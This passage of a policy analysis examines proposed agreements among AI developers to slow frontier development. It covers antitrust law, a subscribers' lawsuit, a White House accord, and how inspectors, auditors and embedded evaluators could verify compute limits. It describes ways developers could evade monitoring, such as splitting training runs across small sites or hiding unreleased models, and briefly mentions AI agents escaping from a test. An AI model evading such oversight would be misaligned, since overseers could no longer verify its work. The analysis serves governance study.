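Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok chatbot, posted "Dario is right" on the day the essay appeared. The news agency ANI reported the post in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026), along with the reply from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. He welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but, as Huamani reports, did not think OpenAI had to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting.

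Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, also responded favorably. Miller writes that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed "variations" of the proposal, so their replies don't show that they agreed to a common text. None of the quoted replies contains a limit on training, a date or a penalty.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded to the plan without endorsing it. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behavior, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This is a good argument about harm to a company's own customers, but it is weaker for an incident like the one in July, where the company attacked was a bystander.

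### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the users are in Florida and California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, and that this makes a subscription worth less.

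The plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down on its own. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous." The Supreme Court took much the same position in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), when it rejected engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe structures.

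The harder part of the case is proving that the companies made an agreement. American courts do not infer one merely because rivals say or do similar things. The complaint relies mainly on the public replies of September 12. It also cites a July statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the signers as high-ranking employees of several developers, and they were asking governments to act. Neither the replies nor the statement shows what any company promised to do. The plaintiffs would also have to show how good the models would have been without an agreement.

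The damages could still be large. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a slowdown made the service worth 5 percent less to them. Each subscriber loses $1 a month. Together they lose $120 million over a year, which antitrust law triples to $360 million. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still described the suit as new on November 8, and no ruling seems to have followed by early December.

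### Sharing safety information and agreeing on pace

Suppose two developers both plan to release a model in March. If one tells the other how its agents escaped from a test, both can fix the flaw and still compete to release first. If they design a safety test together and each releases its model once it passes, the releases may be delayed, but each company's date still depends on its own results. If they promise that neither will release before June, they have agreed on the pace of releases, and a company that is ready in March must hold back a product its customers want.

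Former officials differ in emphasis on which agreements the law allows. David Lawrence, once policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, wrote that agreements to prevent catastrophic risk increase output and competition. Clubic reports that he thinks the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. The doctrine lets rivals accept a limit on competition if a legitimate joint project reasonably needs it. The shared test in the example fits this well, but the promise to wait until June fits only if the companies can explain why safety work requires that date.

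John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers hurt themselves by talking about slowing down. Antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output and give much less weight to its stated purpose. Bergmayer thinks the companies could have emphasized joint safety protocols and presented delayed releases as a consequence of them. In his essay, Amodei instead makes "slow the pace" his central demand.

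Roger Alford, a law professor and former senior official of the same division, warned that rivals could also face charges of fixing quality if they jointly decide not to adopt safety measures. The European Commission fined carmakers the equivalent of about $1 billion because they had cooperated on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A common AI safety standard could create the same problem if no developer did more than it required.

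Developers can still make a reasonable case for a waiver. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that doesn't, and the public may be no safer. Amodei argues that coordination would let every developer spend time on safety without giving up its commercial position. Conversations about safety can also turn unintentionally to the pace of development. For example, an engineer who explains why a training method is dangerous may reveal when the company's next model is due. Cautious lawyers will therefore forbid some talks that a court would have allowed, and a class action filed six days after some public statements has probably added to their caution.

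But some agreements need a waiver more than others. Companies were already cooperating on some security matters. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions an April report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their technology. For incident reports, the case for a waiver rests mostly on lawyers' caution. The case is strongest for limits on pace, where the legal risk is real, but those agreements could also harm customers the most.

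Critics also doubt the developers' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, though it too supports a structure for safety talks. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the proposals would burden new companies and benefit established ones. Developers could want both safety and an advantage over new companies, and the terms of an exemption matter more than which motive is stronger.

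### Legal routes that already exist

Informal approval from officials would not protect a pacing agreement, just as it did not protect the defendants in *Socony-Vacuum*, and the active supervision test covers only state programs. Four existing federal routes offer firmer protection.

| Route | What companies get | Would it cover an agreement on pace? |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan | Companies can ask, but private plaintiffs can still sue |
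| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts weigh a joint project's benefits against its harms; registered projects risk actual instead of triple damages | Probably not, if it restricts each member's separate research |
| 2014 statement on cybersecurity | Guidance that properly designed sharing of technical threat information is unlikely to break antitrust law | No |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defense against antitrust suits for actions within the approved agreement | Possibly, if officials make the required findings |

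To get a business review letter from the Justice Department, companies must disclose their plan in full, and the department can later change its position. The process would suit a plan for exchanging incident reports, because the companies could specify in advance what they will share and leave out. A letter would reassure them about prosecution but would not protect them from private challenges, and it was subscribers who first challenged "pacing."

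Congress passed the research statute in 1984 and later widened it to cover joint production. A project gets the lower damages if its members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days. Two developers could use it for joint research on detecting deception in AI models. But the statute doesn't cover most agreements that restrict members' other research, so it probably wouldn't cover a promise by the developers to delay their own training runs. Holland & Knight calls the protection partial and warns that pacing raises problems beyond antitrust, including trade secrets and directors' duties to shareholders.

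In their joint cybersecurity statement, the Justice Department and the FTC reasoned that technical details, such as the signature of a malicious program, are very different from prices or business plans. An account of how AI agents escaped from a test is similar enough to those technical details for the same reasoning to apply, but a training schedule is not. The statement is guidance and does not bind courts.

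The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to what Amodei wanted. It requires the president or a delegate to find that conditions may directly threaten national defense, which includes protecting critical infrastructure, and the attorney general to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the purpose. Officials then help develop the agreement and monitor it, whereas Amodei had said the government need not take part. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Using it to hold back a product would stretch it considerably and would require an administration that believed the danger was real.

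### What US officials answered

In April, before these events, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, told a Semafor conference that he would consider "creative solutions." But he also said that his division was watching how AI companies shared information and would crack down on unlawful collaboration.

President Trump responded in September by calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX," according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the exemption a pretext for building a cartel. On October 7, Koenig reported that the administration had described the companies' request as "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

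Between those statements, on September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump promised to name someone to oversee it.

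The accord relies mainly on auditors for monitoring. An auditor can tell a company's board that its staff ignored a safety rule, for example, that they ran a model outside a secure system. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding." A company that disregards its auditor risks embarrassment and the president's anger, but it can't be fined.

None of the accord's reported terms limits how fast a company may develop AI, so the accord is not a pacing agreement. Because it is voluntary, it also could not have exempted anyone from the Sherman Act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credits the accord with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators.

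### From a waiver to a law

That second essay, which Amodei published on November 30, proposes a federal law for the leading developers only. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. All leading developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.

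The fourth principle would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next ones, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. If each model builds its successor after a 90-day wait, a developer can produce at most about four new models a year this way, however fast the AI works. A 60-day wait would allow six. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, which would allow 26. The rule does not limit how much each model improves on the last, and its effect depends heavily on who decides that a model is "much more capable."

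The fifth principle would stop the training or deployment of models that pass capability levels set by an agency without corresponding improvements in safety. Amodei proposed no figures for these levels, so nobody can yet say how much the rule would slow developers.

A law of this kind would avoid most of the antitrust problem. Companies would be obeying the government rather than keeping a promise to their rivals, so they would need a waiver only if they also negotiated limits among themselves. The law would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. In September, Amodei called regulation the most effective method, in a passage that The American Conservative quotes. In November he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

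Other company heads voiced support the same day for rules that somebody else would have to write. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios report, describes a memo in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

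Sacks replied that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while companies with many small custom models cannot. Amodei would regulate only the leading developers, so this objection applies mainly if lawmakers define that group too broadly. But safety advocates also worry about small models, because users can download some of them and remove their safeguards, so a law limited to leading developers would leave some of the risk unaddressed.

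Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states can add to, and that complying with it should not shield a company from liability for harm. But a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which later leaked, would have overridden significant parts of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing.

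Some of the steps the companies have taken need no permission. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which Amodei described as a voluntary experiment. The subscribers accept in their complaint that a company may postpone training on its own. The evaluators have also begun work, but thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers are not giving them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect the developers' intellectual property. The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence because Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

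Eleven weeks after the first essay, Axios reported no new laws and no real enforcement. Any bill will probably have to wait for the Congress that meets in January 2027. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of that Congress.

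## What the cartel record implies for agreements among AI developers

An agreement to slow AI development would face many of the problems officials had with cartels, such as finding out what firms are doing and punishing violations. But some of the history applies poorly because a cartel, unlike such an agreement, exists to make its members richer. Comparisons below without a named author are untested inferences from the historical cases.

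### Where the comparison breaks down

Cartel members expect to earn more together than they would by competing, so the threat of collapse discourages cheating. A limit on AI development may cost every member money. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in open competition and $9 billion under the limit. If it cheats and the agreement collapses, it earns $10 billion again. Under the repeated version of Taylor and Klein's condition, no amount of patience would then keep the developer from cheating without an outside penalty. Developers might still prefer the limit if it protected them from a disaster or saved them the cost of racing, but officials could not count on that.

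The small number of leading developers should make an agreement easier to sustain. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. When an agreement has few members, they need less patience to keep to it, and each can watch its rivals more closely.

A violation of an AI agreement may be much harder to undo than a violation of a cartel agreement. Sumitomo sold 33,000 tons of steel over its limit in Japan and made up for it in the next quarter. An AI developer could not do the same if an illegally trained model escaped. Officials would need to catch the violation while it was happening, whereas the NRA usually waited for a complaint.

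Customers usually paid more when cartel members kept to their quotas. If AI developers kept to a training limit, subscribers would wait longer for better models, but the public would benefit if the limit prevented a catastrophe. A rule that helped a cartel cut output may therefore be a useful model for a safety agreement.

Finally, governments may want AI to advance quickly. Roosevelt's officials wanted firms to obey the codes but rarely punished those that broke them, while President Trump has dismissed the danger that a limit would address. Congress may disagree with him from January 2027, when Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some members of both parties support safety rules for leading developers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation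 In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. A company that expects officials to lose interest has less reason to obey them now.

### What inspectors could see

The easiest cartel rules to check concerned large physical things, such as blast furnaces and cement kilns. The AI equivalent is a data center full of specialized chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used for AI). Smaller sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. The paper cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which located the buildings that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips and traced 15.7 million chips to an owner. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public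 information, so governments could find more. But hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

Inspectors could check what the chips are doing at sites a company has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes devices that sample the data passing between chips, and sensors that record their power use. The traffic could reveal a large training run even if the company claimed that its chips were only answering customers' questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would also put inspectors on site. These checks resemble the hosiery code's monthly returns, in which the figures for production, stocks and shipments had to agree.

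A developer might try to avoid inspection by dividing one training run among several small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that this will become easier and that inspectors may therefore have to monitor sites with only hundreds of chips.

### Progress that a chip count would miss

Counting chips has the same weakness as counting cotton spindles, because output also depends on how well firms use them. For a training run,

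effective compute = computation used × efficiency of the method

Suppose a rule limits each run to 100 units of computation. If researchers find a method that gets the same result with half the computation, a 100-unit run can achieve what previously took 200, and the company's reports will still be accurate.

Research of this kind can be very hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so developers often need a bigger test, which inspectors have a better chance of noticing.

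Anthropic's recent progress suggests that this gap already matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the company's internal data for 11 weeks in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this.

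Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but considered this figure very uncertain. METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Even so, an inspector who tracked only the growth of training runs would have missed the speed-up. A hard cap could still have slowed Anthropic, because METR ruled out faster growth in compute but did not rule out growth itself.

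Tests of released models would have missed part of the speed-up too. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once but otherwise kept its old pace. A developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, so a rule on internal use needs observers inside the company.

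### What auditors and embedded evaluators could see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits. Its cost estimates are rough, and its dates for the two highest levels depended on large investments soon after January 2026.

| Assurance | What auditors get | What they could detect | What a company could still hide | Cost | Feasible |
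|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks of testing a model from outside, with a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Other models, undisclosed training runs, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| Moderate | Months of access, with staff interviews and samples of training logs | Careless practice and selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training runs and long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
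| High | Years of access to all models and relevant records | Most concealment, including large undisclosed runs if compute records are adequate | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| Very high | Continuous checks, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

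A company that breaks a training limit will try to hide it, so a serious limit seems to need at least high assurance. The White House accord requires much less. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to aim to have a board committee review compliance by January 31, 2027.

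Anthropic has gone further with METR. In October, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Without seeing the architecture, they could miss some of the same progress that a chip count misses. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticize these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

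Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Competing companies can therefore accept the same outside observer, at least for a month-long pilot.

Redactions limit what everyone else can learn. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the report on Anthropic's acceleration, which was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the evidence could give others a roadmap for going faster.

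McCandlish's concern resembles the problem with the steel code, whose reports could help competitors as well as officials. The same problem applies to agreements among AI developers, and it is a reason to give the full evidence to an independent public body instead of publishing it. Brundage and colleagues include such a body in their high-assurance audits.

### An invented developer decides whether to cheat

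Firms broke the NRA codes once they stopped expecting punishment, even though the formal penalties had not changed. This finding probably applies to AI developers better than any other from the cartel record, because it concerns how firms weigh risk rather than what they sell. The example below illustrates it with invented figures.

A law limits how much compute a developer may use in one training run. If the developer secretly exceeds the limit, it expects a lead over its rivals worth $4 billion. It also avoids the $1 billion that obeying would cost, mostly in idle chips. If officials catch and punish it, it expects to lose $10 billion in fines and canceled contracts. Taylor and Klein's one-period condition, with both kinds of penalty combined, becomes

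p × F ≥ L + c

where p is the chance of punishment as the developer sees it, F is the penalty, L is the value of the lead and c is the cost of obeying. The right-hand side is $5 billion, so the developer obeys only if it puts the chance of punishment at 50 percent or more. At 20 percent, it expects to lose $2 billion and comes out $3 billion ahead by cheating. At 80 percent, cheating leaves it $3 billion worse off.

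Detection deters a developer only if it expects punishment to follow. If inspectors would discover the run 80 percent of the time, but the developer thinks officials would punish only half the violations they discover, then p, the chance of punishment as the developer sees it, is 40 percent, and it cheats. The NRA often had this problem because it never acted on many of the violations it knew about.

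Officials could also withdraw the illegal model before it earned anything. The developer would then lose its lead as well as paying the penalty, and the condition would be

p × (F + L) ≥ L + c

The table gives the lowest chance of punishment that would make the developer obey.

| Value of the lead | $10 billion penalty | $50 billion penalty | $10 billion penalty and withdrawal of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
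| $1 billion | 20% | 4% | 18% |
| $4 billion | 50% | 10% | 36% |
| $19 billion | Impossible | 40% | 69% |

If breaking an agreement gives a developer a lead worth $19 billion, a $10 billion penalty would not deter it, even if punishment were certain. Officials can't raise the penalty without limit, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Forcing the developer to withdraw the model helps because the developer loses more when the lead is more valuable, but officials must act before the developer uses the model to build a successor.

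Distrust of rivals makes cheating more attractive. Suppose the developer with the $4 billion lead believes there is a 30 percent chance that a rival is cheating, and that a cheating rival would cost it $10 billion unless it cheats too. This adds $3 billion to its expected gain from cheating. With a $10 billion penalty and no withdrawal, the chance of punishment needed to deter it rises from 50 to 80 percent. Reliable monitoring of its rivals would lower the chance needed.

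Employees who report violations could raise the chance of detection at little cost. Scher considers whistleblowers one of the best ways to find secret projects and points to the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions it collects. Under the same rule, a $10 billion fine would earn an informant at least $1 billion. If 50 people know about an illegal training run, and each independently has a 3 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one of them will. If AI systems do most of the work and only five people know, the chance falls to 14 percent.

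Expectations about enforcement could also change faster than they did in 1934. A business owner then had to hear about many unpunished violators to be confident that cheating was safe. With only a handful of developers, everyone would watch how officials treated the first violator they caught, and a single pardon might persuade the others that they could cheat safely.

### Who writes the rules and chooses the inspectors

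Large steelmakers controlled their industry's code through votes based on sales, and quotas based on past output favored firms that had stopped growing. Both problems could return if the leading developers wrote a pacing agreement. Holland & Knight lists three things such an agreement could limit: training compute, how companies structure training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Each limit would affect companies differently.

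The lesson from the steel quotas applies to limits based on a company's own past compute use, but much less to a common ceiling. Suppose one developer used 100 units of compute last year and a newcomer used 10. A rule that lets each company use 20 percent more than last year would allow them 120 and 12, widening the gap from 90 units to 108. Under a cap of 100 for everyone, the newcomer could catch up.

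Inspectors may also depend on the companies they inspect, as NRA code authorities depended on fees from their industries. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, one of Anthropic's paid evaluators, already did other business with the company. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial ties to the developers they assess.

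METR is more independent. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though developers give it free access to their models. METR (2026) also reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But a company that dislikes such criticism can still choose another evaluator unless the law prevents it.

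### Who stays outside

Unregistered Japanese spinners could profit from the limits that others obeyed, and a developer outside a pacing agreement could do the same. The problem may be worse for AI, because one reckless developer could cause the harm that the agreement was meant to prevent, whereas an outside spinner made a cartel less profitable.

China is the most obvious gap in an American agreement, because American law can compel American companies to join but can't order Chinese developers to slow down. China Daily, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced," according to Tom's Hardware.

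Governments have some power over outsiders through the supply of chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this supply chain is concentrated enough for governments to track every new AI chip. Limiting chips would be easier to justify than MITI's threat to limit Sumitomo's coal, because chips are more closely related to the purpose of the agreement. But it would not remove chips that outsiders already own, and more of those outsiders will have enough if dangerous models come to need less compute.

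### How members leave

When German courts narrowed the right to leave a cartel, they mostly hurt customers, because a firm that left could have cut its price. Narrowing the right to leave a safety agreement may instead benefit the public, because a developer that could leave on a day's notice could prepare a forbidden training run in secret and start it the next day.

An agreement that nobody can leave could continue after the reasons for it are gone, as some long-standing Japanese cartels may have done. One compromise would be a fixed term, with a real review before each renewal and a long notice period for withdrawal. If a forbidden training run takes three months, six months' notice would give governments time to respond before the developer could lawfully start it.

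### How clear the legal permission is

Doubt about the law encouraged Japan's oil companies to stop keeping minutes. AI developers that fear lawsuits have the same reason to put less in writing, since their lawyers' incentives are much the same. Having fewer written records would deprive officials of evidence they need.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the US Justice Department's antitrust work, has offered a modest remedy, saying that any leading developer with a concern "would get a meeting," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Most of the experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but saw value in official guidance. Guidance may be enough for sharing incident reports, but the oil cases suggest that companies would need a statute to jointly limit training, and that it should cover only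 the terms they have disclosed.

### The case that state backing would make an agreement hold

Japanese cement firms scrapped capacity on schedule under MITI's plan. The plan covered only about two dozen firms, and inspectors could see their kilns. A limit on very large AI training runs would have similar advantages, because few companies can afford such runs and the data centers are hard to hide.

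Several developers also claim to want to slow down if their rivals do too. If they mean it, the government's main job would be to assure each of them that the others are obeying, which is easier than forcing unwilling firms to obey. A law could bind the rest, control over chips could restrain many newcomers, and the power to withdraw a model would reduce what a developer could gain by cheating.

No cited author makes this whole argument. Koopmanschap and Barten support an important part of it, since they expect that inspectors could prevent violations at monitored sites, by shutting off the power if necessary. But they assess only technical feasibility and leave out legal and commercial obstacles.

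### The case that it would fail or protect the largest developers

Firms that could not openly cut prices under the NRA gave hidden discounts instead. Developers under a compute limit could similarly put more effort into better methods and unreleased models, which are harder to observe. Faster progress would also make cheating more valuable. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, a three-month head start now gives a developer about as much extra progress as a six-month one did before.

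The government might then hesitate to punish a company it regards as a national asset. Officials in 1933 avoided suing even small firms, and an AI developer could argue that withdrawing its best model would help China.

The same agreement could still burden new companies. An audit that costs $5 million a year takes 0.05 percent of a $10 billion budget but 10 percent of a $50 million one. One expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications."

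An agreement can fail to restrain large firms and still entrench them. NRA firms kept their antitrust exemption for about a year after many had stopped obeying the codes. Large AI developers could likewise evade an agreed limit while the agreement still protected them from lawsuits and smaller competitors. Ending the exemption automatically when officials can no longer verify compliance would reduce this risk.

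The optimistic case is stronger than the pessimistic one for a legal limit on the largest training runs, under which inspectors visit known sites and officials can withdraw a model, but weaker for an agreement to slow AI progress as a whole, because the pace of progress is hard to measure. Even with 11 weeks of internal data, METR could only estimate that the current pace was between 1.3 and 3 times the old one. With that much uncertainty, an official could rarely prove that a developer had exceeded an agreed pace by 20 percent.
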